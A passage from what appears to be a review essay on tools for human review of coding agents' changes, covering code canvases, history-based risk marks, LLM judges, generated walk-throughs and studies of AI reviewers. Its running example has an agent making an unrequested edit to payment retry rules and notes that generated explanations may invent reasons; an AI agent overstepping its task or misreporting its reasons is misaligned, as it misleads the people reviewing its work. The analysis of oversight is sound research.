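The missing test also has no natural place on the canvas, because there is no new code to display. The developer could pin the plan beside the changed files and tick off each changed file on it, which would leave `tests/test_orders.py` unticked.

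### When the agent edits the code again

Suppose the developer asks the agent to send the email after the payment, and the agent edits the files again. The canvas has to load the new code and redraw the arrows without changing the layout. The old code should stay available until the developer has compared it with the new code.

As with a structure map, the layout stays stable only if the tool can recognise the same code after an edit. Code Bubbles saves arrangements using the full names of functions, and Bragdon, Reiss and colleagues warn that this would cause problems when developers rename, move or delete functions.

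Notes can go out of date even if the software attaches them to the right code. The note "sent too early" becomes false once the agent moves the call later. The software can't easily check whether a note is still true, but it can flag any note beside code that has changed since the note was written.

Morrice and colleagues' second study tested what happens when a familiar layout changes. Twenty people found the same three Thumbview files six times, then looked for them six more times after the software changed the layout. They couldn't use search for the first five seconds of each attempt, which may have made the delays longer than they would be in practice. Before each change, they took about three to three and a half seconds to find a file.

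| Change to the layout | Extra time on the first return | Extra time on the second return |
|---|---|---|
| The file moved down its column | 0.90 s | −0.30 s |
| The file moved to the top of the next column | 8.57 s | 1.07 s |
| The file moved to the top of its own column | 5.32 s | 0.37 s |
| The file moved one column to the left | 1.29 s | 0.34 s |
| Nothing moved | −0.05 s | −0.24 s |

The paper is inconsistent about which of the five changes caused statistically significant delays, reporting two in its introduction and four in its discussion. Still, large moves slowed people down much more than small ones, and most of the delay had gone by the second return.

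That is reassuring for a project that changes slowly. In the study, only one of the three files could move, and after that the layout stayed the same. An agent can add, move or delete many files in one run and do it again a few minutes later, before the reviewer has gone back to any of them twice. Reviewers might have to keep relearning the layout. Morrice and colleagues are developing marks that guide users from a file's old position to its new one, which could help.

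### Whether the arranging is worth it

A canvas also needs a large screen. On a 24-inch monitor, Bragdon, Reiss and colleagues could fit 11 to 14 functions from a typical feature into Code Bubbles without collapsing any code, compared with eight or nine in Eclipse. With the longest functions, the number fell to three or four. Developers doubted that bubbles would work well on small monitors. Shrinking the code to fit more is a poor solution because several programmers in the early tests found small text hard to read.

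Connections become harder to follow as the canvas fills up. A set of *n* functions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need a connection, so 11 functions have 55 pairs and 30 have 435. Most of these pairs won't be connected, but arrows between distant functions can still cross a lot of code. Code Bubbles makes it easier to follow one path at a time by highlighting the arrows that lead to the function the user points at.

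Arranging files will rarely save enough time finding them to make up for the time it takes. Given the time savings measured for Thumbview, a reviewer would need about 80 to 170 file switches to recover two minutes spent arranging. The stronger reason to arrange code is to compare parts that affect each other. For the shop, opening three functions side by side takes a few clicks and could reveal the early email. Arranging all six changed files would add little, because the email template and the settings can each be checked on their own.

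## Risk marks, explanations and AI reviewers that direct attention

With a canvas, reviewers decide for themselves which code to open. Other tools suggest where to look by marking risky lines, explaining the change or having a second AI system review it. Heander and colleagues worked with practitioners and the software company JetBrains to develop a design that combines all three for reviewing agents' multi-file changes.

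### A review workflow designed with developers

In the first workshop, 17 people who regularly used AI coding tools wrote down 64 challenges in reviewing LLM-generated code, sorted them into four groups and voted on how serious each group was. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous" and lack of control received five. Code quality and the user interface received none.

The most common topic was broken code, with 13 mentions, followed by code that didn't match the developer's intent, with eight. Heander and colleagues focused on trust calibration instead, because they thought tools should address both of these problems while the agent writes the code. That choice is debatable, since finding broken code is one of the main reasons to review code.

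Seven of the 17 participants returned for a later workshop, where they sketched tools on mockups of a code editor and arranged their sketches into three levels.

| Level | What the reviewer sees | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Diagrams with the changes highlighted, a guided explanation, and how much text the LLM processed for each part | Orders, Mail and Payments, all marked as changed |
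| File analysis | One file at a time, with risk marks and an AI system's verdict | `payments/client.py`, with a warning |
| Code snippet review | One chunk at a time, linked to the relevant parts of the prompt and the LLM's reasoning | The email edits, next to the request for a confirmation email |

The design has seven building blocks, which Heander and colleagues call constructs:

- A *chunk* is the smallest group of edits that works on its own.
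- *Risk-per-line* shows how risky it is to change a particular line.
- *Risk-per-file* does the same for a whole file.
- The *judge* is an LLM that looks for bugs, false claims and security problems, and gives its verdict as red, yellow and green lights.
- A *walk-through* is a generated tour of the change that explains the reasons for it.
- *Zooming in and out* moves the reviewer between the three levels.
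- The *security cage* limits what the agent can do and shows those limits to the reviewer.

The links between chunks and the prompt could help the shop's developer notice the edit to `payments/client.py`. Nothing in the prompt asks for new retry rules, so that edit should have no link. But if an LLM makes the links, it might connect the edit to the request for emails anyway.

### What people thought of the design

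Heander and colleagues built a prototype with prewritten verdicts and explanations, and showed an animated demonstration of it in an online survey. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 as LLM-generated, based on clues such as completion time, similarity to other answers and leaked prompts. They did not validate this filter, so the remaining 43 responses may include generated ones. About a third of the 43 respondents had taken part in earlier workshops.

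| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating of the overview level | 3.50 out of 5 |
| Rating of the file-analysis level | 3.69 out of 5 |
| Rating of the code-snippet level | 3.91 out of 5 |
| Would use a tool with these features | 72% |
| Expected to make better decisions about merging | 63% |
| Expected less review effort than with their current tools | 63% |
| Expected less effort in judging trustworthiness | 52% |

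The respondents watched a demonstration but did not review any code, so their effort figures are predictions. They never had to deal with a wrong risk mark or a misleading explanation. The survey shows that the design appeals to experienced developers, but it does not show that the design saves them time or helps them find errors.

Respondents were most sceptical of the security cage. Several found its purpose unclear or thought it redundant, since developers usually set an agent's permissions before it starts work. Heander and colleagues kept it because no other construct covers what the agent does outside the proposed code, such as installing software.

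Five respondents also wanted to move freely between views instead of following the three levels in order. That seems sensible for someone who already suspects a problem. If the shop's developer sees `payments/client.py` in the file list, they should be able to open it without going through an overview first.

### Marking rarely changed code as risky

The workshop participants proposed basing risk marks on the project's history. If developers have rarely changed a line or file, the tool treats a new change to it as riskier. Heander and colleagues give no formula, but a simple version for files would be

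*risk* = 1 − *n* / *n*ₘₐₓ

where *n* is the number of earlier commits that changed the file and *n*ₘₐₓ is the number for the most frequently changed file. With invented histories for the shop's files, the marks would be:

| File | Earlier commits | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| `mail/sender.py` | 0 (new) | 1.00 |
| `mail/templates.py` | 0 (new) | 1.00 |
| `notify.py` | 2 | 0.96 |
| `payments/client.py` | 5 | 0.90 |
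| `orders/service.py` | 40 | 0.20 |
| `config.py` | 50 | 0.00 |

The rule correctly draws attention to the payments edit and the deletion. But it gives the email template the highest possible score merely because the file is new, and it marks `orders/service.py` as fairly safe, although the agent put the email call in the wrong place there. A tool should at least show new files as having no history instead of scoring them.

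Marks on individual lines might do better. The new email call has no history, but a tool could use the history of the lines around it. The tool would flag an insertion just above the `payments.charge` line if nobody had touched that line since the shop opened, but not if developers often edited that part of `place_order`.

A file can also have few changes for reasons unrelated to risk. The rule would give the same mark to payment code that rarely changes because it works and a mistake would be expensive, and to an old help page that rarely changes because nobody reads it.

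Defect prediction, an older research field, estimates which code is likely to contain bugs, often from a project's history. Its models commonly treat frequent changes as a warning sign, the opposite of the workshop's rule. Heander and colleagues mention a product, CodeAnt, that counts "historical volatility" as a risk signal, along with how much of the system a fault could affect.

Both rules can be useful because one may measure how likely an error is and the other how much harm it would do. Code that changes often may be complicated or unfinished, and so more likely to contain an error. A change to long-stable code may be less likely to be wrong but may do more harm if it is. A single score that combines the two would be hard to interpret, so a tool should show the reviewer why it marked each file.

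Nobody in the workshops or the survey tested whether the rule finds errors. One way to do so would be to apply it to past changes with known faults and calculate

*lift* = share of faults in the marked lines / share of lines marked

Lift is the share of faults found in the marked lines divided by the share of changed lines that are marked. If a tool marks 20% of the changed lines and those lines contain 60% of the faults, the lift is 3. A lift of 1 is no better than marking lines at random. The marks would also need to beat simpler guides, such as starting with the changes that weren't in the plan.

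### Test coverage and model confidence

Test coverage records which lines ran during the tests. Some of the survey's respondents wanted to see it next to the judge's verdict. Coverage is useful for showing where the tests provide no evidence. In the shop, it would show that the import in `returns/service.py` never ran, as long as the tool displays coverage for unchanged files too.

Test coverage is weak evidence that a line is correct. A test that places an order with a valid card runs the misplaced email call and passes, so the line counts as covered. A tool that coloured covered lines green might therefore make reviewers less careful about silent defects.

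Model confidence is another possible signal. An LLM generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A tool could combine the probabilities of the *n* tokens in a line:

*confidence* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For a line of four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is about 0.68. The 0.3 might come from a harmless choice, such as whether to name a function `send_confirmation` or `send_receipt`. A model that fails to account for declined cards could also put the email call in the wrong place while assigning high probabilities to those tokens.

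Some respondents wanted the chunks coloured by the LLM's confidence. Heander and colleagues also suggest that trust could be higher for simple code that the model is likely to get right, but they collected no data on whether the model's confidence predicts errors. Until someone tests this on the model being used, a green mark for high confidence could hurt the review more than it helps.

| Signal | Early email | Changed retry rules | Broken import in the returns code |
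|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely changed files | Low risk | High risk | No mark, though deleting `notify.py` gets one |
| Test coverage | Covered, so it looks safe | Depends on whether a test makes a payment fail | Shown as never run |
| Model confidence | Could be high or low | Could be high or low | No mark, because the agent wrote nothing there |

### Labelling code as written by an LLM

A simpler way to direct attention is to label LLM-generated code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Participants reviewed four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each, while a device tracked their eye movements. Two of the files contained passages labelled as generated by an AI tool called CodeForgeAI, along with the prompt supposedly used to generate them.

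The tool didn't exist, and people had written all the code. Most of it came from versions of open-source projects that predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Some participants saw each passage with the label and others saw it without, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. For one six-line passage, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15 seconds. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Labels made little difference for very short passages.

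The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no measurable effect on jump length, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But jump length is only an indirect measure of thoroughness, and someone who looks at a passage for longer may also be thinking harder about it.

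Twelve participants said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style or inconsistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logical errors. If the shop's developer were in the first group, the label might draw their attention away from the misplaced email call.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven used it to understand the code, and two did both. Khojah and colleagues recommend making prompts available on demand in the editor, without storing them as code comments. For a coding agent, the tool would need to keep the whole conversation, because the user may have changed the task along the way.

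The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't assess whether participants found them, so the study shows that a label can hold people's attention but not that it helps them catch errors. If an agent wrote the entire change, labeling all of it also wouldn't help the reviewer decide where to look first.

### How AI reviewers work

An AI reviewer is an LLM system that reads a proposed change and comments on it. CodeRabbit is a widely used example. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it uses a copy of the repository, a graph of the code's dependencies, the results of more than 25 conventional checking tools, the project's past issues and developers' earlier feedback. It can also look up documentation on the web.

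Many AI reviewers rank their findings by severity. According to Heander and colleagues, Claude Code runs several reviewing agents that tag findings by severity, and Codex comments on GitHub mainly about findings at its higher priority levels.

Severity describes how bad a problem would be if it were real, but not how likely it is. Suppose an AI reviewer warns that the shop might charge customers twice, a problem that would cost £10,000 but has a 1% chance of being real. It also warns about the early emails, a problem that would cost £1,000 and has a 90% chance of being real. The expected costs are £100 and £900, but a list sorted by severity puts the double charge first. An interface could show severity and likelihood separately, though the LLM may estimate both badly.

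### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on CRBugBench, a set of past pull requests with known bugs. It has 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private repositories. People found some of the bugs during review and others after the change had merged.

Each AI reviewer received a copy of the repository, the change, and the pull request's title and description. It wasn't told that there was a bug. It returned a list of findings, ranked by severity, and three LLMs voted on whether any of them matched the known bug. The score was

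*recall@k* = tasks with the known bug among the first *k* findings / all tasks

On the open-source tasks, the best system, which used Claude Opus 5, had a recall@5 of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, scored 47.7%. The best system caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those that had got past human reviewers and were found later.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's repositories. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the bugs, which more often required knowledge of code outside the diff. The systems also did worse on larger and more varied pull requests. An AI reviewer should therefore be more likely to catch the shop's misplaced email call than its broken import, because the email and payment calls are both visible in one hunk.

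The systems spent most of their time reading and searching, and rarely ran the code. The one with Claude Opus 5 ran it in 9.7% of its steps. Some also relied on misleading descriptions or comments. If the shop's agent described the new retry rules as a fix for duplicate charges, an AI reviewer might accept that explanation without checking whether duplicate charges had ever occurred.

Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a system that reports the known bug along with four that don't exist gets a perfect score, even though the four false findings make extra work for the reviewer.

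### How developers respond to AI reviewers

Lin and colleagues studied how useful CodeRabbit's comments are in practice by examining developers' replies to 31,073 of them in 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with one another and rejected 56.3%.

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem it described didn't exist | 43.3% |
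| The developer had chosen the simpler or weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred their own style | 18.3% |
| It was outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with the issue | 4.7% |

Rejected false alarms made up about 24% of all comments in the sample (0.563 × 0.433 ≈ 0.24). Of these false alarms, 43.4% came from CodeRabbit misinterpreting the code it was commenting on, and nearly as many came from it misinterpreting how the wider system worked.

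About 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects had received a reply, so the figures may not represent the rest. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree with a comment, and to fix the problem without replying when they agree. They can also be wrong to reject a comment. The data ends in September 2025, and the share of accepted comments had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

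Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hide them. The best model identified 87% of the rejected comments. Developers had rejected 68% of the comments it would hide, and had accepted or discussed the rest. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 76%. That is only four points above what a filter that hid every comment would score, if the test sample had the same rejection rate as the full dataset.

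*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers in 300 open-source projects. Among suggestions that included replacement code a developer could apply directly, developers adopted 16.6% of those from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

The gap exaggerates the difference in usefulness between AI and human reviewers. AI reviewers included replacement code in 56.6% of the conversations they started, and people did so in 20.8% of theirs, perhaps mostly when they were sure of the answer. Among a sample of AI suggestions that developers hadn't adopted, 28.7% were incorrect, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the code in a different way, so the AI reviewer may have been right that something needed to change.

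Over 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or reported defects, but when people reviewed agents' code, 17% of their comments were questions or other attempts to understand it. On the shop's pull request, "Why did the retry rules change?" would be a very useful comment even though it doesn't report a defect.

### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer based on the same model as the agent may share the agent's misunderstandings, which can also appear in the agent's own map of the code. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an AI reviewer commented first on an agent's code, so their adoption figures come almost entirely from reviews of code submitted by people. In 94% of those 928 conversations, the agent was reviewing its own work. Agents' code may therefore get less independent review than people's code. *Who Pays the Review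 Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing of AI-generated pull requests.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested different ways of checking an LLM's solutions to 105 programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| The model criticises and revises its own work | 77% |
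| A separate copy of the model reviews the work | 77% |
| Two separate copies review the work | 75% |
| One copy reviews the work and another challenges the review | 87% |

Qiu and Gill think self-criticism failed because the same model made the same mistakes in both roles. The last result shows that a model can still help check its own work if another copy challenges the review. But the gain was only about ten problems, and the method used more rounds of revision.

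At first, the same arrangement did worst of the methods Qiu and Gill compared when they used it to write comments on 100 real pull requests. In one case, the challenger raised a real bug and the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code. The challenger then dropped the objection, and the final review left out the bug. After Qiu and Gill required both copies to support their objections with evidence, the arrangement did best. But they tested this change on the same pull requests that had revealed the problem, so it may help less on others.

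An interface should therefore not present agreement between AI reviewers as proof. Showing the findings they disagree on, with the code each side cited, would help more.

### Generated walk-throughs

A walk-through explains a change without necessarily judging it. *Why explainability is the new observability layer for pull requests* (Gubitosa, 2026) describes the walk-through in CodeRabbit's review interface, which groups related edits, puts basic code before the code that depends on it, and adds a plain-language summary to each block of changed lines.

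Gubitosa, writing for CodeRabbit, acknowledges that this cannot determine whether a change fits the system's long-term design or the product's direction. He reports no measurements of whether the explanations help reviewers find errors.

The summaries are most reliable when a reviewer can easily check them against the code. For example, a reviewer can check in the diff that "the number of payment attempts falls from three to one", but "this prevents duplicate charges" is a reason that the LLM may have made up.

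Heander and colleagues' design shows reasoning beside each chunk. That reasoning may be invented too, so reviewers should use it only to find things to check, such as an assumption that every payment succeeds.

### Whether people neglect unflagged code

An AI reviewer that catches most bugs could still do harm if people stop looking for the others. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and others from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

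Developers who were given a review to start from commented mostly on the places it had pointed out, while those who started without one commented on much more varied places. Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's findings. With GPT-4's help, they reported more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones.

They also saved no time, even with the complete review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This is a reason to doubt the survey's predictions about the three-level design. Most respondents expected it to reduce effort, but they had only watched a demonstration.

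The programs had at most 528 lines, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. A better AI reviewer misses fewer problems, so there are fewer for people to overlook. But people's tendency to follow its comments is a form of automation bias, and it may not weaken as the comments improve, since developers may then have more reason to rely on them.

Whether an AI reviewer helps overall depends on the kind of fault. The chance that a person using one catches a fault is

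*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

where *r* is the chance that the AI reviewer flags the fault, *a* is the chance that the person accepts a correct flag, and *u* is the chance that the person finds a fault that wasn't flagged. These invented figures show how the result can differ:

| | Fault visible in the diff | Fault in an unchanged file |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer flags it (*r*) | 80% | 20% |
| Person accepts the flag (*a*) | 90% | 90% |
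| Person finds it if it isn't flagged (*u*) | 20% | 10% |
| Person catches it with the AI reviewer | 76% | 26% |
| Person catches it without the AI reviewer | 50% | 40% |

In this example, the AI reviewer makes people much better at finding one kind of fault and worse at finding the other. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, participants with AI help changed where they looked, but didn't find significantly fewer serious problems than those without it. An AI reviewer could plausibly make people miss some faults, particularly ones like the shop's broken import, but the experiment doesn't show that this risk outweighs the benefit.

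One possible remedy is to show the AI reviewer's comments only after the developer has looked at the change, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial at the company WirelessCar of two tools, one that showed an AI review at the start and one that helped only when asked. Developers generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was. The trial recorded their preferences, which may differ from what helps them find the most faults.

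As a compromise, the interface could delay the comments only for risky changes, such as the edit to the shop's payment code. It could also list the files the AI reviewer opened. If the reviewer never opened `returns/service.py`, the developer would know not to treat the absence of comments on that file as evidence that it still works.
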